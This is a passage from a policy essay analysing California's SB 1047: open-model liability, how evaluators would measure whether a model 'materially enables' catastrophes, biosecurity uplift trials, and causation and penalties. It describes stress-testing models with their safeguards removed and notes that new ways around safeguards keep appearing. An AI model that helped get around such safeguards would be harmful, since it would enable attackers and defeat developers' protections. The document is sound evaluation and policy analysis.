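The August amendments addressed some of this by excluding harms that the developer's release had not materially enabled. But a harm could still count if the fine-tuning worked because of the original model's general scientific ability. The developer would then have had to show that it had taken reasonable care over what others might do with its model.

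Brooks's complaint about $10 million of modification was therefore partly justified, and his figure may even have been too low because fine-tuning had a separate compute threshold. Developers had to consider the possibility that such modifications would be unsafe, but they did not have to guarantee that every one would be safe.

The amendments did settle a related dispute. Some critics believed the bill required developers to be able to shut down copies of a model that other people had downloaded, which is impossible. Brookings considers this reading of the June text understandable, because the text required a way to shut down "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it. In the final text, the requirement covered only models under the developer's control.

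Mowshowitz defended the remaining duty using the example of Meta, which publishes the Llama models. He argued that Meta would have no problem under the bill if criminals could have caused the same catastrophe without Llama. If they needed Llama and Meta had no reasonable way to prevent the catastrophe, then Meta should not release the model.

This is a good answer to the claim that SB 1047 banned open models. But anyone who gives it also concedes that the bill would have stopped some releases, which is what Lofgren feared. Brookings similarly conceded that open release would become harder if juries found it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. It added that this would matter only to the extent that negligence law did not already require the same care.

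Mowshowitz's dilemma also leaves out the benefits of a release. A model might slightly increase the risk of a catastrophe but help thousands of researchers and small companies. A court applying the reasonable care standard can weigh such benefits, but people could still disagree about the result. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. Supporters of the bill could reply that the agency was advising on what to do at the time, while the bill concerned future, more powerful models.

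### The cost of not knowing

An unclear law can discourage people even from doing what it allows. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that courts might eventually clarify the bill's terms, but that developers would hold back in the meantime, during a critical period for AI. Its main example was "reasonable assurance", which the August amendments replaced with a term that courts have long interpreted. Brooks thought "reasonable" was still too vague, because developers would learn what it meant only from a jury at trial. He predicted that few developers, if any, would release open models.

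Suppose a company thinks publishing a model carries a 1% chance of a $600 million judgment. The expected cost is $6 million, before lawyers' fees. A company that sells access to its model might easily accept this, but one that gives its model away might not, even though it would probably never be sued and might well win if it were. Uncertainty can therefore discourage the release of open models more than closed ones, even if the law treats them the same.

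This does not show that SB 1047 would have stopped most open releases. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and victims of a disaster could already sue developers for negligence, so only the cost the bill would have added is relevant. The bill would have let the Attorney General sue and required developers to write down the risks they knew about, which could help a plaintiff. It would also have specified which precautions a court would consider, which might have reduced developers' uncertainty.

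Some of the uncertainty came from misunderstandings of the bill. Mowshowitz mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that no agency could lower the $100 million threshold for covered models, although the bill gave no agency that power. A large developer's lawyers would have known this, but investors and programmers who relied on news reports might not have, and some could have abandoned projects that the bill did not cover.

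## What would evaluators have had to show before release?

SB 1047 would have required a developer to investigate whether its model could materially enable a critical harm, record the findings, and take reasonable care in responding to them. No one would have had to prove that a model was safe, and no state agency would have had to approve its release. But the bill did not specify how to measure material help, so evaluators would have had to work that out.

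### The duties in order

The California Legislature's final text required a safety protocol before training. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure that took "reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is the clause that omits "materially". The procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" and address later modifications, so testers could not look only at the version the company planned to sell.

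The protocol had to explain how the tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or build another covered model in a way that might enable a critical harm. This must have looked speculative in 2024, but companies now measure something close to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 reports that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a later estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. An evaluator would also have needed some reason to think the new model would be dangerous, because helping to build a successor is not itself a critical harm.

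Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill did not define this phrase either, but it probably meant that the model could do so under realistic conditions. A model that usually refused dangerous requests could still have counted as reasonably capable.

The developer then had to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. It had to keep these records while the model was available and for five years afterward. The duty to record applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and it gave outsiders no right to see the records.

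Within 30 days after release, and every year after that, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement to the Attorney General. The statement would have had to describe the outcome of the assessment, the testing behind it, and the critical harms the model might reasonably enable, and give contact details for any outside parties the developer had relied on. The Attorney General might therefore not have seen the results until after the model was on the market.

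The outside auditor would have had access to unredacted material and would have had to report any violations found, assess the company's internal controls, and sign the report. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy. Annual audits would have begun in 2026, but the state's binding rules for them were not due until 2027, so the first auditors would have had only their profession's general best practices to follow. The audit covered every duty in the section, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Auditors could fairly easily have checked whether a company ran the tests it promised, but judging whether the remaining risk was acceptable would have been much harder.

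The yearly statement is good evidence that developers did not have to prove their models safe. In it, a senior officer had to assess the risk that the company's own protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm, which would have been pointless if the bill had required proof of safety.

Unclear test results would not have automatically barred release, but a developer could not have relied on ignorance. A court could have considered the "quality and rigor" of the investigation. A company whose tests were inconclusive because the question was hard would have been in a much better position than one that had chosen a test too weak to answer it.

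### What a test of "materially enable" needs

The bill did not prescribe a method, but its definitions imply that a complete test would need five things:

1. A harm on the bill's list, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.
2. A type of attacker, such as a novice working alone or a team of trained virologists.
3. A baseline for that attacker.
4. A measured difference between the baseline and what the attacker can do with the model.
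5. An argument that this difference could lead to mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparable.

Because the bill made an exception for public information, the comparison group should have search engines, textbooks and any AI models too small for the bill to cover, but no covered models. Testers who gave the group nothing would count help that the bill excluded, and they might miss help that the bill included if they gave it a rival's covered model.

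In tests with experts, evaluators would also need to compare the results with what those experts could already do without the model. Help that fell outside the bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information might still be immaterial to an expert.

The fifth step is the hardest. Suppose N groups a year try to build a weapon with a model's help. The model raises each group's chance of building a working weapon from p0 to p1, and a fraction q of working weapons cause mass casualties. The expected number of additional disasters per year is then

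N × (p1 − p0) × q.

If ten groups try to build a weapon each year, the model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and one in five working weapons causes mass casualties, the model adds an expected 0.04 disasters a year, or one every 25 years. If only one group tries every ten years, it adds one every 2,500 years. A test would give the same result in both cases because it measures only the change from 1% to 3%.

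The formula also depends on what "materially enable" means, because it counts only disasters that would not have happened without the model. If any more than trivial contribution were enough, evaluators would also have to count disasters that the model helped with in this way but that would have happened anyway. In the first example, the total could be as high as 10 × 3% × 1/5 = 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years.

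| Step | What testing can supply | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Signs of where the model is most capable | Which harms to investigate |
| Attacker | Results for people like the participants | Who is likely to try, and how many |
| Baseline | How participants do without the model | Which tools the comparison group should have |
| Difference | An estimate with a margin of error | Whether the difference is material |
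| Catastrophe | Evidence about some of the steps | Whether attackers could complete the rest, and how much harm would follow |

Even a perfect experiment would therefore leave an evaluator with a good deal to argue about.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with this kind of work in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

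The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether someone completed three tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

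The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it, so the result does not show that the models were useless.

The trial was imprecise because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

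Other results were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of those without them succeeded, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models got that far.

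After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of completing the three main tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If, as assumed earlier, everyone who would succeed without AI would also succeed with it, then about a quarter of the successes with AI depended on it, or 57% at the top of the range. The best estimate therefore falls well short of showing that AI was probably necessary for any given success, but the range does not rule that out.

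### What the trial would have let an evaluator write

If a developer had run this trial on its own covered model, its evaluators could fairly have written that the model did not measurably help novices complete the main tasks, and that any average benefit was probably modest. The results would not have justified a claim that the model gave novices no material help.

Evaluators would also have had to explain how the trial differed from the comparison in the bill. The trial's comparison group had no AI models at all, while the bill treated models below its thresholds as ordinary public sources. If small models are useful in a laboratory, the trial would have overstated the help that counted under the bill. It could also have understated the help. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants never needed advice on buying equipment or finding a supplier. Those given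 models could use them only during sessions, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, although the work included judging the health of cells by eye.

The trial's tasks also fell far short of making a weapon, so an evaluator would have needed separate evidence on whether someone who finished them could make a dangerous pathogen, produce enough of it and spread it. Low completion rates are somewhat reassuring, because an attacker would have to complete every step. But a 5% success rate is not negligible if many people try and a single success could kill thousands.

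The trial provides almost no evidence about experts, because all the participants were close to beginners. Within that group, the researchers found no sign that biology experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells. They suggest that experts may benefit more because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask better questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. But even a modest improvement could matter more for them, because they have the staff and equipment to use it. The paper recommends reporting results separately for each type of user. That would have suited the bill, because an average could hide material help to one type.

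An evaluator also could not have relied on the trial for newer models. It began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, a weakness that later models might not share. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. These were the company's own judgments, not results of a similar trial, but they are much more relevant to a 2026 release than a null result from 2025.

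### Baselines in two recent assessments

Two assessments from November 2026 state what they compared a model with. Neither used quite the comparison that SB 1047 implied.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam did not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating therefore compares Beam with other AI models rather than with the internet.

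As part of the assessment, 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

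Reflection AI concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial cannot really support this. It had no group without an AI model, so it could not measure how much either model helped beyond internet access alone. The company also acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant. Ten people per group is very few for detecting rare successes. Even if a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten participants using it would write one.

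The company also had conflicting evidence. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly, and 31% was enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. A high score on written questions does not show that a novice can use the knowledge, but an evaluator under SB 1047 would have had to explain why the trial deserved more weight than the test.

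If Kimi K3 was itself a covered model, showing that Beam was no worse than Kimi K3 would not have satisfied the public-information exclusion. The comparison might still have supported an argument that Beam's help was not material.

Beam might not have been a covered model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and its initial training used 23.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's original threshold. Later training, including four weeks on about 10,500 chips, added to this, so the total is uncertain. If Beam stayed below the threshold, it would have counted as a public source. A company testing a larger model could then have given Beam to its comparison group, which would probably have made the larger model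 appear less helpful.

The other assessment concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the system card passages Mowshowitz quotes, participants used the model on demanding scientific problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. In the virus exercise, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

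This baseline is closer to the bill's because it represents people working without the model. But graders and participants estimated it, and nobody observed a group doing the same work unaided. Time savings are also hard to interpret. If the work took 16 hours with the model, the model saved roughly 13 working days. That could be decisive for a group about to be arrested, but it would matter little to a group prepared to spend two years on a weapon, unless the model saved as much time at many other stages.

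### How the companies' thresholds compare

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with making known weapons. The higher, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it functionally replaces the rare experts needed to develop them. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that it was unclear what score would have been high enough.

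CB-1 is closer to SB 1047's test. The bill's weapons category did not distinguish between known and new weapons, and material help with a single stage could be enough. A model well below CB-2 could therefore have been "reasonably capable" of materially enabling a critical harm. A developer that placed its model at CB-1 would probably have had to record a positive result or explain why an attacker with that help would still be unlikely to cause mass casualties.

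A positive result would not have prevented release. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with expanded biological safeguards, which is roughly the sequence intended under the bill.

Thresholds for cyberattacks match the bill less closely. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can reach the company's "Critical" level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It can also reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attacks on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

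A model could fall short of both and still materially enable a critical harm. For example, it might give a criminal gang precise, step-by-step instructions for a well-known kind of attack on a badly defended water system. The attack would be neither new nor autonomous, but it could do enormous damage. Conversely, a model might reach OpenAI's threshold by breaking into systems whose failure would cost far less than $500 million. A developer could have used such a threshold as a warning sign, but would still have had to carry out the bill's assessment.

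### Were there any agreed tests?

Anthropic had opposed most pre-harm enforcement because best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies used inconsistent methods and often reported too little detail for their results to be interpreted. For example, Meta publicly reported its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which said it had not detected a meaningful uplift. SB 1047 would have required much more detailed records.

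Studies of how much AI helps people also vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several, including a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant benefit, an Anthropic trial with 30 experts that also found none, and a laboratory study with only eight people. Another trial found ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4.

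Two studies published in February 2026, which used some of the same models, show the sharpest contrast. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks and found that models could enable people with limited training to perform at or above expert level. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the first study's 57 novices as 4.16 times as accurate with AI help. The second study, by Hong and colleagues, found no significant benefit in a physical laboratory. The two results are compatible because analyzing a sequence on a screen is a different skill from keeping cells alive. But a developer could have made similar models look either very dangerous or nearly harmless by reporting only one of the results.

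The bill required developers to take reasonable care and to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it did not require a standard test. A company could have met the reasonable care standard by running several kinds of tests and being honest about where the results differed, and it could not have been faulted for not using a method that did not yet exist.

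This is a good reply to the claim that the duty was impossible to meet, but a weaker reply to Anthropic's complaint that the duty was unpredictable. The state's own guidance was not due until 2027, and without agreed tests, an expert witness could nearly always suggest a better test afterward.

### Testing for what other people might do

Critics who worried about other people's modifications also had a point about testing, because a developer cannot test every version of its model that someone else might create. For example, someone might connect the model to tools that did not exist during testing.

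A developer can test the most obvious modification to a model, which is removing its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing each model both with its safeguards and in a version that does not refuse requests. The second test approximates what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model, and it is especially important for open-weight models. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses with them, it may be reasonable to sell monitored access but not to publish the weights.

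SB 1047 did not explicitly require both tests, as Bowen and colleagues point out, but it came closer to doing so than they suggest. They quote its general clause on "other appropriate measures", but the testing clauses required developers to consider both safeguards and later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A developer that tested only the protected version would have struggled to meet those requirements.

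Both tests show only the least an attacker could do, because testers may not find the best way to use a model and new ways of getting around safeguards keep appearing. A developer could allow for this by fine-tuning the model on relevant public data and leaving a margin for error. The developer could not reproduce a determined group's private data, and reasonable care would not normally have required it to try.

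### How exactly could others repeat the tests?

Anthropic asked the Legislature to lower its expectations for "completely precise and independently reproducible testing procedures". Because training can take months, the company thought it impractical to specify every later test in full before training began. It compared safety plans to "wet clay" and feared that detailed rules would lock the industry into poor practices.

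The final bill addressed much of this objection. Before training, developers had to identify a testing procedure but no longer had to list specific tests. They had to keep detailed records only later, and they could revise their protocols as they learned more. Anthropic had also worried that the July text might prevent outsiders from testing a model before its developer had, but the final restrictions did not apply to using a model exclusively for "reasonable evaluation".

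The bill still required records that would let third parties replicate the procedure, though not necessarily the result. In trials with people, another team could copy the recruitment rules, tasks and scoring that Hong and colleagues used and get a different success rate, because a few participants can change it substantially. A different rate would not show that the first team had kept bad records.

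Tests that depend on scarce experts are harder to replicate in practice. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgment about new weapons, notes that this judgment relied heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Few outside groups could recruit similar specialists, even with a complete description of the procedure.

Some details are also dangerous to publish. Reflection AI's scoring guide for the influenza exercise left out several key steps so that it would not help an attacker. Under SB 1047, a developer could have kept such details in its records and redacted them from what it published. The auditor could have checked them, but other scientists would mostly have had to trust the auditor.

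## What would the Attorney General have had to prove after a harm?

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaching SB 1047's safety duties. To win the bill's largest penalties after a disaster, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer violated the bill and that the violation caused the harm. Proving that a model had "materially enabled" the harm would not have been enough, and in some cases would not have been necessary.

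### Three causal links

The bill used three causal links, which are easy to confuse because they all lead to the same harm.

| Link | Where the bill used it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| From the model to the harm | Definition of critical harm | Did a covered model or its derivative cause or materially enable the harm? |
| From the developer's conduct to the harm | An exclusion from that definition | Did the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model cause or materially enable the harm? |
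| From the violation to the harm | Penalty clause | Did the developer's breach of the bill cause the harm? |

Suppose a gang uses a covered model to shut down a power grid, doing $600 million of damage that it could not have done without the model. Both the model and the developer's release of it materially enabled the damage. Suppose also that the developer complied with every duty in the bill except hiring an outside auditor. That failure is a violation, but it didn't cause the blackout, because an auditor would have found nothing else to fix.

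The penalty clause, in Section 22606 of the California Legislature's final text, covered a violation that "causes" death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The clause did not repeat the words "materially enable", so the ordinary test of causation probably applied, and under that test the developer in this example would not have owed the penalty.

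Now suppose the developer had instead skipped its tests for help with cyberattacks. The Attorney General would have had to show that the tests would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added a safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped the gang. If the chances of these are 90%, 90% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier steps happened, the chance that the violation made the difference is

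0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 49%.

That is just short of "more likely than not", even though each step is likely. The Attorney General could have replied that the developer had a legal duty to respond to dangerous results, so the court should assume it would have. The chance would then be 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, and the state would win. Judges and juries don't usually do this arithmetic, but a real case could easily have depended on whether the court made that assumption.

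It would have been easier to connect the harm to a violation of the ban on risky releases. If the release was unlawful, the Attorney General would only have had to show that the gang would have failed without the release. Proving that the risk was already unreasonable when the developer released the model would have been harder.

The same distinction exists in ordinary negligence law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a powerful system without checking how people might misuse it or adding effective safeguards. A criminal uses the system to write a destructive computer worm, and would have failed without it. The criminal would also have failed if the system had had reasonable safeguards, and only this second fact connects the harm to the missing safeguards.

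### Harms too small to be critical

The penalty clause did not mention critical harm or set a minimum amount of damage. Suppose a developer fails to take reasonable cybersecurity measures, and thieves copy its model and use it to steal $2 million from bank customers. The Attorney General could have sought the penalty even though the loss is far below the $500 million threshold for a critical harm. The cybersecurity duty did not depend on critical harm either, so the developer violated the bill, and the violation caused a theft.

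On a literal reading, the thieves' copying of the model might have been enough, because the clause did not specify whose property had to be stolen.

A smaller harm would have helped the Attorney General's case less if it was unrelated to the danger that made the developer's conduct unlawful. Suppose a developer releases a model despite an unreasonable risk that it will help someone make a biological weapon, and a scammer uses it to write emails that defraud a retiree of $50,000. Even if the scammer needed the model, the release was unlawful because of the weapon risk, not the emails. Negligence law usually limits responsibility to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless, and a court would probably have read the same limit into the penalty clause. That limit would not have protected the developer if one person had died in a failed attempt to use the weapon, even though one death is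 not "mass casualties".

The Attorney General would never have had to prove that a critical harm had occurred. The words "materially enable" would have mattered mostly in proving a violation of the bill, because most of its safety duties concerned the risk of a critical harm.

### Connecting the harm to a particular model

After an attack, investigators might not know whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who steals someone's bank login with the help of an AI system. The victim might never find out that AI was involved.

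SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make the actions of their models and derivatives, and any resulting critical harms, traceable to those models. The bill did not prescribe a method. A company that sold access to its model could have kept records of each account's prompts and the model's outputs, but a company that published its model's weights would have had no such records for other people's copies.

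An earlier draft also required developers to make harms traceable to "any user responsible". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted those words in June, so the final duty was only to make harms traceable to the model.

Good records would have shown what help the model gave, but not how much that help contributed to the harm. If a gang's account contained 200 questions about power grids, the Attorney General would still have had to find out what the gang already knew and what it could have used instead of the model.

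Poor records would have made it harder to prove a case against the developer. They could also have violated the attribution duty, but failing to keep a record rarely causes an attack, so the main penalty would usually have been unavailable for that violation alone. The developer would still have had a reason to keep good records, because a court could have considered its documentation when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

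### Proving a lack of reasonable care

The Attorney General would have had access to evidence on each of the bill's four factors for judging reasonable care:

- *The quality of the protocol.* The Attorney General could demand the unredacted text.
- *How faithfully the developer followed it.* Audit reports and whistleblowers could have revealed lapses.
- *How it compared with rivals' protocols.* The Attorney General could request those too.
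- *How rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk.* The records of tests before release would have been the obvious place to start.

The second factor, taken alone, would have rewarded companies for promising little. A developer that promised twenty safeguards and implemented nineteen would have looked worse than one that promised five and implemented them all. The other factors would have corrected for this by letting a court also consider the quality of the plan.

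The list did not strictly apply to the ban on risky releases, because that ban did not mention reasonable care. But a court would probably have considered the same evidence in deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

### Penalties, damages and court orders

For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, regardless of the amount of harm. For a later violation, it was 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, roughly the smallest the bill covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

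These maximums are small compared with the damage from the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. A $10 million penalty is 2% of the $500 million threshold for a critical harm. The June draft would have allowed larger penalties because it capped them at 10% and 30% of the total cost of developing the model, excluding labor.

The clause left open two questions about how to calculate the penalty. If a developer both skipped its assessment and failed to add safeguards before the same release, the Attorney General could have argued that one of these was a "subsequent" violation, which would have raised the maximum total penalty for a $100 million model to $40 million. The developer would have replied that the word means a later offense, not a second charge over the same release. It is also unclear whether the original training cost would have counted if a company spent $40 million fine-tuning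 someone else's $150 million model. The maximum for a first violation would have been $19 million if it counted and $4 million if it did not.

Damages were separate and had no cap, so they would probably have been the larger sum after a catastrophe. The June draft described them as damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text said only "monetary damages", so the Attorney General might not have been able to recover every victim's losses. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes damages as a way to redress "harms caused by violations", which suggests that victims would have benefited and that the violation still had to cause the loss. The Attorney General could also have sought punitive damages, but the California statute cited in the bill allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, not ordinary carelessness.

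A developer could not have used its terms of service to shift liability under the bill to its customers. Putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money would not necessarily have protected it either. If a group of companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged its structure to limit liability, and that structure would have frustrated recovery, a court could have held each company liable for the whole amount.

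The Attorney General could also have asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, over any violation, even one that caused no harm. Until August, the bill expressly mentioned shutting down or deleting a model as possible orders. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. This gives developers some reassurance, but the bill itself did not state that limit, and it let courts grant "any other relief" they considered appropriate, so a court could still have ordered a shutdown.

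### Anthropic's proposal to punish only bad results

In its July letter, Anthropic proposed a system that relied mainly on deterrence. The state would require each developer to publish a safety plan but would not decide what was in it. If the plan fell short of best practices in a way that "materially contributed" to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had partly caused it.

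Anthropic argued that this would let companies keep improving their methods and would make use of what they knew about their own models. It would also let companies that doubted the danger do less, "at their own peril".

| | Anthropic's July proposal | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that could lead to liability | A catastrophe | Any death, injury, property damage or theft |
| What had to contribute to the harm | A shortcoming in the safety plan | A violation of the bill |
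| How it had to contribute | "Materially contributed" | "Causes" |
| Enforcement before any harm | Failing to write, publish or follow a plan; lying about it; imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties for imminent threats to public safety; injunctions over any violation |

The final bill was stricter than the proposal in most ways, but arguably more lenient about causation. Suppose proper safeguards would have cut an attacker's chance of success from 70% to 40%. Then 30/70, or about 43%, of successful attacks depended on the missing safeguards, which is less than half. The Attorney General would probably have failed to prove that the violation "causes" the harm, even though it would be natural to say that the weak plan materially contributed to it.

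Deterrence is also especially limited for catastrophes because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $20 billion risks a disaster that would cost $200 billion, it faces at most a tenth of the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. This is a good argument for some enforcement before anything goes wrong, which the final bill kept.

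In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. It liked that the bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of the developer's safety plan, but still worried that the Attorney General could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach".

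Dean Ball read the same amendments much less favorably. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that Anthropic had wanted the safety plan to determine, or largely determine, whether a developer was liable, while the final bill made it just one of many things a court could consider. He acknowledged that some people disputed his reading of the proposal, and Anthropic's letter supports both readings. In the summary, Anthropic proposed making a defective plan the basis of liability, but in the detailed list of changes it asked only that the plan's quality be "a factor" in judging reasonable care. The Legislature adopted something close to the detailed request. Ball also understated how much the plan mattered, because three of the bill's four factors were about it.

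### Would this have been strict liability?

Ball feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", backed by state safety guidelines. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that strict liability makes someone responsible for a harm regardless of fault. Negligence, by contrast, requires proof of carelessness.

The bill's wording mostly points away from strict liability. Gabriel Weil's 2024 essay *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, first published by Lawfare, criticized the spring version for not imposing strict liability on developers. It argues that without it, developers would impose the costs of their risks on everyone else. In a May 20 open letter, Senator Scott Wiener (2024) wrote that he had rejected "automatic liability for damage caused". The August amendments then made reasonable care the main standard.

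This answers the claim that the bill's text imposed strict liability, but Ball was worried about how the law would work in practice. After an attack that killed thousands of people, a court might find it hard to believe that any safety plan had been good enough. Developers also had to consider the state's guidance, so a company that departed from it for good reasons could have looked careless afterward. These are real risks, but hindsight can distort any negligence case. The bill's requirement to record tests and risks in advance might have helped a careful developer show what it had reasonably believed at the time.

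AI developers already faced some risk of strict liability under existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts could treat AI systems as products, or treat developing them as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a city. They think courts would be reluctant to take the second approach. SB 1047 would not have changed either possibility.

### How much of the liability was new?

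In its August 2 letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that SB 1047 would create new civil liability. It wrote that contracts between developers and users already limited many negligence claims, especially those for purely financial losses. It argued that the bill would add expensive duties, large penalties and possible shutdown orders, which could suddenly cut off startups that relied on a shut-down model.

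The firm was replying to a July 1 letter in which Senator Scott Wiener (2024) pointed out that people could already sue developers under tort law if a model contributed to harm. Existing law let any injured person sue over any model, while the bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models. On a podcast by Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, he called existing liability "profoundly broader". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), other supporters similarly noted that "reasonable care" echoed existing law.

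Wiener was right that developers could already face negligence suits. As a Lawfare article puts it, courts "don't need to wait for legislation" to allow such suits. The contracts that Andreessen Horowitz mentioned offer developers little protection from lawsuits by victims of a terrorist attack, who never agreed to the terms. The firm's point is stronger for financial losses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should expand negligence law to cover economic injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which suggests that the law does not reliably cover it now.

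Wiener's letter made the bill sound narrower than it was. It said the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Three weeks later, Anthropic objected that the state could seek large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. The August amendments limited those penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. That limit would have been unnecessary if Wiener's description had been correct, and even with it, the final bill did not require a catastrophe.

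According to van der Merwe and colleagues, existing law left it unclear when courts would hold a developer responsible for negligently enabling someone else's crime. Many courts might have allowed such suits, but others might have rejected them, as some have rejected suits against gun manufacturers. Under SB 1047, a California court could not have dismissed the Attorney General's case on the ground that developers had no duty to guard against misuse.

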